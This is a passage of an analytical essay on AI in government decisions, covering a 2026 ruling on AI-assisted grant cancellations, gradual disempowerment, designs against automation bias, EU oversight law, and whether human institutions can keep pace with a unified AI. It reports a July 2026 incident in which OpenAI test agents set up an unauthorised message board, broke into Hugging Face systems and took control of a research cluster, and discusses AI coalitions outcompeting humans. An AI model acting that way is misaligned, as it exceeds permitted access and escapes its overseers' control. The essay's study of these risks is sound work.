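The challengers did find out in one case, about grants rather than regulations, that a federal court decided in May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The endowment's staff had rated earlier grants by how closely they touched on subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of DOGE, a White House cost-cutting team, then looked for more to cancel.

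One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" and pasted a short description of each into ChatGPT. He asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI" and limited the answer to fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT flagged a history of how the plastics industry had changed city building codes. It also flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not a project for veterans in West Texas.

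Nobody told the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling grants. He objected that some of them gave no justification, but added, "it's your decision". DOGE staff ignored the objection, wrote the notices and typed his signature at the bottom.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She didn't base the ruling on the test for arbitrary decisions, so it doesn't settle Ascher's argument about rubber-stamping. But she did hold that once the government adopts an AI's classifications in an official action, they are the government's own. If other courts follow her, officials won't be able to shift the legal blame to a machine, although they may still feel as if they had.

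The case also shows how hard it can be to find out what an institution did. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more. She relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that requires "genuine justifications for important decisions". A fluent explanation that a model writes after officials have decided would fail that test, if someone could prove the order of events.

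The endowment's earlier chairs had also approved most of what reached them. They accepted its council's recommendations on new grants more than 90 per cent of the time, because they trusted the process behind them. Their deference was reasonable because panels of scholars, the endowment's staff and the council had already discussed each proposal.

Speed helped the people who cancelled the grants much more than the people who lost them. DOGE staff first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March 2025 and sent most of the notices three weeks later. The court provisionally blocked the cancellations later that year, but its final ruling came thirteen months after the notices.

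### Staying able to judge

Officials learn to recognise a bad plug standard largely by having written some. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts a gradual loss of such skills once relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. Good evidence about officials is lacking, but a study of doctors suggests that the loss can begin quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to spot growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This is a warning sign more than proof, because the patients in the two periods may have differed and doctors may have become busier.

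Officials who check the software still need the skill they used to get from doing the work. If they get worse at finding flaws, their checks become less useful, and the ministry will have a good argument for doing fewer of them. McQue reports a similar worry from Priestley, who thinks that replacing newly qualified lawyers with AI could damage the legal system because the profession would eventually run out of senior lawyers.

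### A state that no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from single ministries to whole societies. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because citizens deliberately steer them, for instance by voting. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and do the state's work, and citizens can refuse. They suspect that this need does more than voting to keep governments responsive. They point to countries that live off oil revenue, where rulers depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

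If AI did most of the work in an economy, taxes on its profits could fund the state, and AI could also staff much of the police and civil service. Elections might continue, while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law said. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose leverage this way without any AI seeking power, because each institution adopts AI that works better and competitors that hold back lose ground. They conclude that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

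The humanities case is a small example of the mechanism. The endowment's staff had judged that certain grants had nothing to do with DEI, but Fox needed only a language model and a spreadsheet to produce reasons for cancelling them. Before language models, an outsider would have needed people to write those reasons, and some might have refused.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions will come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The paper argues this without measurements, but its starting point follows from simple arithmetic. Once preparation of the plug standard is ten times faster, the other stages account for 95 per cent of the cycle instead of two thirds. Any manager who still wants to save time will then look at consultation and authorisation, because there is little else to cut.

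*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a series of handovers to AI, each reasonable on its own, can weaken people's ability to challenge decisions until they have formal authority but no real influence. It calls this loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. By this standard, a ministry that approves every AI-drafted proposal today has not permanently lost control if it could return to human drafting next year. Returning would be harder for a ministry whose last experienced drafter has retired.

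### Replies to the argument

The most detailed criticism, a post called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI is aligned, the people who own it and run the leading states and companies will stay in charge. Truthful AI advisers would warn these people before they lost control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The post therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

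This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is much less reassuring to a citizen who wants to know whether the ministry will still listen to her. The post accepts that states could lose their reason to serve people like her. The AI advisers it describes would also belong to the leaders, and an AI that faithfully serves a minister may help that minister ignore the public more skilfully.

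The post also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That would work if people kept the means to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is that they wouldn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that the scenario has society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition while every feedback loop makes things worse. He argues that real societies organise, protest and reverse course, and he expects major conflict before AI reaches the point that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The scholars who lost their grants did sue, and they won, but they could do so because they had independent courts, lawyers and professional associations. His objection therefore depends on the strength of institutions like these.

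Laws that guarantee people a role might be another safeguard, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that somebody has to enforce them. If the enforcer is an AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. The paper accepts that institutions can protect a weaker party by making the stronger one lose from conflict, but only while that loss remains large compared with what the AI can produce.

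*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, says that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. It depends on the effects, such as whether the person is left with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really theirs. A minister who accepts a recall because she has good grounds to trust the software, and who could explain what the recall is for, has probably given up very little.

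### Laws that nobody read

These criticisms compare AI with a kind of lawmaking that many legislatures don't practise. The American congressman John Conyers explained in a 2004 documentary why Congress had passed a major security law so quickly: "We don't read most of the bills." *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, found more than 10,000 state bills copied almost entirely from model bills, many of them written by industries and campaign groups. More than 2,100 of the copied bills became law. Calo told McQue that interns aged about 20 write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them, though he noted that senior staff check their drafts.

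AI can also let people scrutinise laws they could never have checked before. The Estonian who used an AI tool to find the gap in the casino tax was an amateur, and officials and members of parliament had let the gap through. We can't tell from one success how many false alarms such tools raise, but a government can easily ignore a false alarm, and a law that thousands of people can check gets more scrutiny than one passed by a tired committee late at night.

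Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) that AI magnifies the power of whoever uses it, so it can strengthen or weaken democracy. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they expect legislators with few staff to use AI to write more detailed laws, which would leave less for executive agencies to decide. That would return choices to elected officials, but it would also take those choices out of the process that requires agencies to publish reasons and answer comments. American courts don't require Congress to give a reasoned explanation for its laws.

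Schneier and Sanders are not much worried by AI drafting in itself. When the United Arab Emirates announced its plan for AI-assisted lawmaking, they replied that it was not the first case and not necessarily a terrible idea. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil had unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier and Sanders approved of the help, but thought the councillor who proposed the ordinance should have told his colleagues before the vote. They have also warned that lobbyists could use AI to write tiny amendments that benefit a client without anyone else noticing.

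### A machine for finding common ground

AI might even help people deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that laws are legitimate when everyone affected could accept them in a free discussion. People in small groups each write an opinion on a public question. A language model drafts statements that the group might share, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The machine combines these rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the likely favourites. People vote on these and criticise the winner, the machine revises it, and they vote again.

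The study's 5,734 participants, all in Britain, preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, which is like four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. The statements gave weight to minority criticisms and did not simply repeat the majority view. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly that matched the British population.

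The human mediators were not professionals, so the 56 per cent doesn't show that the machine beats a skilled mediator. Participants also never spoke to each other and only responded to text that the machine had written to win their approval. The experiments on biased writing assistants showed that people's views can drift towards text that an AI supplies. The new agreement may have come partly from good summaries of other people's reasons and partly from persuasive drafting.

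Later work has used similar methods outside the laboratory. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, worked with around 138 people during the war in Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of each side supported. The participants were all already working for peace, which must have made agreement easier.

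People may not want an AI mediator, however well it works. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany about taking part in public discussions. Those told that AI would run parts of the discussion were less willing to join than those told that humans would, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. If a mediator put off part of the public, their objections would be missing before anyone drafted a statement. Those who did take part would each have to write an opinion, read the drafts and criticise them, so a ministry that used a mediator would spend some of the time it saved on drafting on argument instead.

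## Which designs protect judgement, and how much time do they cost?

Several designs make people less likely to accept a machine's mistakes, but some of them also make people reject more of its good advice, and researchers have timed only a few. How much the extra time matters depends on the decision. If faster preparation saves nearly eleven months on a plug standard, a ministry can spend a week of that on careful review and keep about 98 per cent of the saving. A commander who gets ten plans in eight seconds may have only minutes to review them.

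### Thinking before looking

In the simplest design, people give their own view before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of "cognitive forcing", which means adding a step that people can't easily complete without thinking. Doctors and pilots used such steps, including checklists, long before language models existed.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for AI assistance. People looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, and identified the right ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals. In one design people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, in another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. Other participants saw the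 suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

When the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient to remove 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 27 per cent for people in the forcing versions. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing versions did about equally well.

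Across all the meals, however, the forcing groups scored 57 per cent and the groups with immediate suggestions 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that, when it was right, the forcing groups scored about 67 per cent and the others about 72. Forcing therefore seems to have gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right, though the five-point loss is only inferred from rounded averages. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 5/(5 + 19) of the time, or about one time in five.

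Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure how long each design took. The 30-second wait must have felt long, because people averaged about 35 seconds a meal for the whole study, including the questionnaires. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A ministry that let its staff choose the design would probably lose the protection within weeks.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research on whether the person or the AI should answer first. People who see the AI's answer first feel more confident and decide faster, but they get stuck on that answer more often. Radiologists who gave their own reading first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate, possibly because experts defend opinions they have already committed to.

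Newer tests use language models, whose output is usually too long to check at a glance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. An AI supplied a plan and a draft for each job, and the researchers had put a mistake into three of the plans. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and a second had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and the rest only clicked "Proceed".

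Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question, but their lead over people who only clicked "Proceed" could be due to chance. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for people's traits, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group.

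That second analysis may have its signs reversed, because it also shows people doing better on the tasks that contained mistakes, while the raw scores show the opposite. If it was predicting wrong answers, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of one, which would be a good result for a question that takes about a minute to answer. Ghosh and colleagues compared mental effort rather than time, and found no significant difference between the groups. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it did worse.

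*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes a gentler version, in which people begin with their own reasoning and the AI adds to it, so they don't have to make sense of a separate opinion. This could suit an official who knows plugs well, but would do less for a minister who has no view yet.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", decision software that shows people the evidence for and against the options they are considering, instead of recommending one and explaining why. A minister considering a recall, for example, would see the evidence for and against it, then the evidence for and against a warning. Miller intends this for fairly important, infrequent decisions in which someone has time to explore the options.

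Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

People who saw the model's prediction agreed with it 74 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53 per cent for people who saw only the evidence. The evidence-only group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right, 24 per cent of the time against 18 per cent. Both groups took about 18 minutes, so the protection seems to have added no time.

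The trade-off is the same as in the meal experiment, with a similar break-even point. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, showing only evidence helps when the model is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. A ministry's software should be wrong much less often. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the design is worthwhile only when accepting a bad proposal does at least 16 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may well be true of a recall but seldom of a routine letter.

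Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that someone earned more than the median, and paid them for accuracy. A lower error score is better, and always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25.

| What people saw | Average error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
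| A recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| A recommendation and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the extra time spent on evidence is a real effect. Evaluative AI took about 26 per cent longer than a bare recommendation and was no more accurate. Only 63 per cent of the people who had to request the evidence looked at both sides every time. The rest may have judged that reading it wasn't worth the effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

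Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Kornowicz's model was about as good as the people using it, so they could learn little from it, and they had to click buttons to see the evidence. Miller had experts in mind, but neither experiment used them.

An AI can still steer people without making a recommendation. In a follow-up by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house strongly favoured the wrong price, and everyone in the evidence group chose it. Prudence has another weakness in a ministry, because she comments only on the options you bring to her. If nobody brings up a new plug standard, she will never mention one.

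### Advisers on opposite sides

AI safety researchers have studied a design called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The researchers hope debate will let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after they read a debate, but fell slightly, from 61 to 60 per cent, after they talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

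*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed at about 50. But each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and debate moved people from below that level to slightly above it. The single-adviser group also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve.

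Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read no more than 600 words, which takes two to three minutes. The studies concentrate on accuracy and confidence rather than time, but this would take a ministry little time. Panels of human judges who used weighted voting did better still, going from 46 to 65 per cent, but they took up several people's time. Weaker language models mostly gained nothing from judging debates, so a ministry could not save time by having a weaker model judge instead.

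An AI can also criticise whatever a group is leaning towards. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing. Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, the group should save its energy and decide without the AI. The complaint is reasonable, because a critic who objects to everything takes up attention even when the draft is good.

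### The honest broker

Governments tried to organise disagreement long before AI. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that an American president should act like a magistrate who hears officials argue for rival policies, questions them, and then picks one of their policies or forms his own. A senior aide, whom George called a custodian and later writers usually call an "honest broker", manages the debate without taking a side. The custodian looks for options nobody is defending, finds someone to defend them, and helps advocates who lack staff or information.

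George's three conditions were that the advocates have comparable information and expertise, comparable standing with the president, and enough time to argue. He didn't say how much time, but it means days of work by some of the busiest people in government. His evidence came from historical cases, so nobody knows how much the method improved the decisions.

AI would make the first condition much easier to meet. A small trade office could get a brief as good as the Treasury's, and every option could have an advocate the same day. The president would still need time to listen, because he wouldn't know the options as well as Eisenhardt's fast executives knew theirs.

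An advocate that argues on instruction is also easier to ignore. James Thomson, who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House, wrote in 1968 that colleagues had turned George Ball, the leading internal opponent of the Vietnam War, into the official devil's advocate. They could listen to him, feel that they had heard the other side, and carry on. A president who knows that software will produce an equally fluent case for anything learns nothing from the fact that it argues against a war. He does learn how strongly his defence secretary believes the case against the war if she makes it at some risk to her career.

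Officials also bring knowledge that isn't in any file, and they have to carry out the decision. A safety inspector who argues for a recall may know which shops ignored the last one. If she loses the argument, she at least understands why the ministry chose a warning. An AI advocate can write her brief but can't make these other contributions, so it makes more sense to keep her in the debate and give her an AI to help.

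The biggest change comes if all the advocates run on one model. Suppose each of five advocates has a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw in the recall plan. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about once in 400 times. Now suppose that, because they share a model, all five miss the same 20 per cent of flaws, and each independently misses an eighth of the others. Each advocate still misses 30 per cent of flaws, but all five together miss just over 20 per cent, so the minister's five briefs are only slightly more likely than one to reveal a flaw.

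Using several companies' models would help protect judgement, though maybe not much. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for biases known from human psychology and found that all seven leaned the same way on four of those biases. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

Two copies of the same model can still hold a useful debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, such debates improved people's accuracy because one copy always had the correct answer to defend. In policy, neither copy is guaranteed to have the right answer. One could argue well for a recall and the other for a warning when the real fault lies in the plug standard.

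The contest between AI advocates may also be uneven. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. An honest broker who uses AI advocates would therefore need to check which side the model takes when it isn't assigned one, and give the other side extra help. The broker should probably be a person, because the broker decides which cases get heard.

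AI might still do some of the broker's work of getting people to share what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose among candidates about whom members had different information. An AI facilitator for the whole group brought out more of the facts about the best candidate, while separate facilitators for individual members were better at helping groups make the right choice from limited knowledge. Both comparisons come from one sample of 414 people, so they only suggest that the two kinds of facilitator suit different tasks.

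### Planted errors

All of these designs are meant to make people look more carefully. A ministry can test whether people are looking by putting mistakes into drafts on purpose and counting how many they catch, because it can't tell this from the approval rate.

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for decades. Software called threat image projection adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. These tests may also keep screeners alert. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one in 100 did. If software becomes so reliable that reviewers rarely see a mistake, planted errors could keep them expecting one.

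Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this for software in the early 1970s. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a year's drafts, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If they also found three quarters of the real errors, there were 40 in total and they missed ten.

This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are half as easy to find, there were 80, and 50 got through. Planted errors tend to be noticeable, such as a wrong serial number, while the worst real ones may be missing options. Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise figure, since finding 15 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

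Planting errors probably adds little time, although nobody seems to have measured this for government drafts. Reviewers would have read the drafts anyway, so the ministry's extra work is mainly writing the errors and removing them. If that takes an hour per error, 20 errors take 20 hours. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct every draft before it takes effect, so that none of them ends up in a signed recall order.

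Reviewers may resent being tested in secret. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial in which 46 doctors each answered 16 questions with a language model's help, without knowing that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on some of the false answers. A ministry has less need for such secrecy than a research trial does. It could tell officials that some drafts contain planted errors without saying which, and that warning alone might make them read more carefully.

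### What the software left out

Reviewers can't catch a missing option by reading only the options they are given. The usual remedy is a list of rejected options with a reason for each. The European Commission's impact assessments already have a section for options that officials discarded early. In the United States, an agency that ignores an obvious alternative can lose in court, as the Transportation Department did over airbags in 1983.

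AI makes the list easy to write, but officials still have to read it, and twelve rejected options with two sentences each take a few minutes. No experiment seems to have measured whether officials use such lists or how much time they spend on them. The flight-planning experiment gives some reason for doubt, since pilots knew what the computer had assumed and several still took its poor route.

A language model can also write, after the fact, a convincing reason for rejecting any option. If it dropped the new plug standard because the prompt asked for quick measures, but the list gives the expense of standards as the reason, the list misleads the minister about why the option is missing. A ministry can reduce this risk by saving each option and the reason when the software drops it. The minister should also be able to bring an option back with one request, so that rejecting the shortlist doesn't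 delay her by a month.

Ji asks institutions to go beyond a list by acknowledging the alternatives that an AI-guided choice closed off and repairing the damage when that choice fails. For the heater, this might mean keeping the work on the plug standard ready to resume if the recall doesn't stop the burns. That would take staff time, which a ministry would only want to spend on important decisions.

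### Spending attention where it matters

No ministry has time to apply every safeguard to every draft, but it can reserve careful review for decisions that are important and hard to reverse. Jeff Bezos popularised this idea in business with his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, which compared decisions to one-way and two-way doors.

Checking a decision is worth less when the decision can be reversed, because there is less loss to prevent. If a ministry can undo a mistake, the loss is only the harm done before someone notices, plus the cost of undoing it. Suppose a mistaken warning about a safe heater costs £10,000 a day, somebody notices after ten days, and the correction costs £50,000. The total loss is £150,000. If 2 per cent of warnings have such a flaw and a check finds half of them, the check is worth an average of £1,500 per warning. If the flaw cost £10 million instead, the check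 would be worth £100,000. Reversibility only limits the loss if somebody is watching for the harm.

Sorting proposals by importance saves a lot of time. A minister who spends two hours on each of 1,000 proposals a year needs 2,000 hours. If she instead spends eight hours on each of the 50 most important and ten minutes on each of the others, she needs about 560 hours, and the important ones get four times as much attention.

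Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where a model predicts that they would help, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. This works for mistakes that the AI makes with low confidence. But in Le and colleagues' experiment, the model got three of the 12 houses wrong with high confidence, and a sorter that relied on the model's confidence would have skipped the forcing step for all three.

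The same misunderstanding can cause both the flaw and the misfiling. Suppose ten of the 50 important proposals have serious flaws, and the AI wrongly puts five of the 50 in the quick pile. If its filing mistakes were unrelated to the flaws, on average one of those five would be flawed. But if the AI overlooked the care homes when it drafted a plug standard, it will overlook them again when it rates the stakes. In the worst case, all five misfiled proposals are flawed, and half of the seriously flawed proposals never get a careful reading.

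If the minister's staff carefully review a random 5 per cent of the quick pile, they have a bit less than a one in four chance of finding any of the five misfiled proposals in a year. It would be safer to set the categories by simple rules that the software can't change, based on how much money is involved, how many people a decision affects and whether the law allows the ministry to withdraw it. The AI could then move proposals into careful review but not out of it.

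Simple rules also have gaps. Officials can split one large decision into several that each fall below the threshold, and many small approvals can add up to a policy that nobody chose. Someone therefore has to periodically review the fast-tracked decisions as a whole, which takes a few days a year rather than a few minutes per draft.

### A legal duty to oversee

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, companies must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

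These duties don't apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing claims for welfare benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers apply from 2 August 2028.

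Much of the software that prepares government decisions may not come under Article 14. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include drafting regulations or advising a minister on a recall. A system that only does preparatory work for one of the listed assessments can also fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles individuals. The Act exempts military uses.

Where Article 14 does apply, it doesn't specify how people should stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants and bad advice still misled doctors trained in using AI. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. Separate checks might catch more errors than the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did, since those pairs worked side by side and caught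 no more than people working alone. Article 14 sets no minimum review time, and how much time it will add is unknown.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. A government can then adopt a faulty or controversial tool and defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision. When the tool makes a mistake, the vendor blames the official for not catching it, the official blames the tool, and neither fixes the problem.

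Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

This seems a better use of time than a signature on every draft, since an agency may make thousands of decisions with the tool after one review. A ministry could gather the evidence Green asks for by planting errors in drafts. It could show, for instance, that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong serial numbers in draft recall orders. But a catch rate applies only to a particular model and the mistakes it makes. If the supplier replaces the model every few months and public review takes a year, the ministry will always be using an unapproved version, unless it repeats the planted-error test with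 each new model and reserves the full review for major changes.

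## Could aided institutions keep up with a unified AI?

Even if a ministry's AI is aligned and drafts well, and officials review the important drafts carefully, the ministry could still lose a contest with a unified AI actor, which acts on its plans without waiting for approval. The strategy-stealing assumption is that human groups can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI with the same resources, and the wait for approval is one reason they might not.

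### Forty-eight decisions a day

An official who decides one prepared choice every ten minutes gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. Better preparation might halve that time, but she still has to read something before she approves each one. AI agents don't have this limit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions. At ten minutes each, one official would need 367 working days to approve that many.

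An institution can partly fix this by using more people. Ninety-two officials could approve all the actions in four days, but each would see only about one action in 92, and none could tell whether the actions made sense together. Extra officials also don't help when each action depends on the result of the last one, because the approvals must happen one after another.

Let t be the time an AI needs to plan and carry out one move, and a the time people take to authorise it. If the humans' AI is as fast as the adversary, the adversary needs t for each move and the humans need t + a. For every move the humans make, the adversary makes

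(t + a) / t = 1 + a/t

| Time to plan and carry out a move | One official takes 10 minutes | A cabinet takes 2 days | Several governments take 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| One day | 1.0 | 3 | 22 |
| One hour | 1.2 | 49 | 505 |
| One minute | 11 | 2,881 | 30,241 |

Faster AI makes the gap wider even when both sides have it, because it shortens t and does nothing to a.

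How small t can get depends on the kind of move. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI systems to run much faster than human brains and in parallel. It also expects the need for physical experiments and equipment to hold back technological progress. An AI can plan a chip factory in a minute, but the factory still takes months or years to build, so a cabinet that needs two days to respond loses very little. An attack on a computer network, by contrast, belongs near the bottom of the table.

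### Agreeing with one another

The last column of the table is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that the governments agree. If each of five governments has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a plan, all five accept it only 59 per cent of the time. They also have to wait for the slowest government, and if each takes a week on average and the times vary a lot, the last answer arrives after about 2.3 weeks. A government that wants an amendment sends the plan back to the other four.

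Christiano calls this problem "short-term unity and coordination" and credits Wei Dai with describing it. Unaligned AIs may have aims that are easy to state precisely, so several of them could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. Humans who want flexible influence have put off deciding how to use it, so they can't write down such a compromise and instead need rules for governing whatever they own jointly. The AIs might therefore form one very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 others to match it.

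Christiano says that the efficiency gained by a large coalition limits how serious this is. Suppose the AIs start with 1 per cent of resources and the humans with 99 per cent. If the AIs' resources grow by 10 per cent more than the humans' in each round of investment, they catch up after about 48 rounds. If the advantage is 50 per cent, they catch up after between 11 and 12 rounds. Humans would have decades to notice the 10 per cent advantage if a round lasts a year, but less than three months to notice the 50 per cent advantage if a round lasts a week.

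Christiano doesn't expect a big problem, because he thinks people have reasonable ways to pool influence. They can divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly and argue later about how to use them, give members a vote to block certain uses, or rely on trusted parties. They can even hold a lottery in which one group wins everybody's influence. On average nobody loses influence in the lottery, but it is hard to imagine a parliament accepting a one in 99 chance of controlling the future and otherwise controlling none of it. Dividing the proceeds is more realistic, and governments already do it in joint ventures. But joint ventures take a long time to negotiate, and Christiano says that many of these methods work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things.

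An AI with a single aim also has an advantage because, as Christiano notes, people care about much more than long-run influence. If an AI with 1 per cent of resources spends all of them on the long run and humans spend a tenth of theirs, he wouldn't be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He thinks this is a one-time gain that a majority could partly take back, for instance by taxing savers.

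### The breach of July 2026

The Hugging Face breach allows a real comparison of speeds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates most of the events, and Hugging Face's own account adds the rest:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Set up a new message board without permission | OpenAI had rebuilt the internal service that agents had misused |
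| 11 July | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

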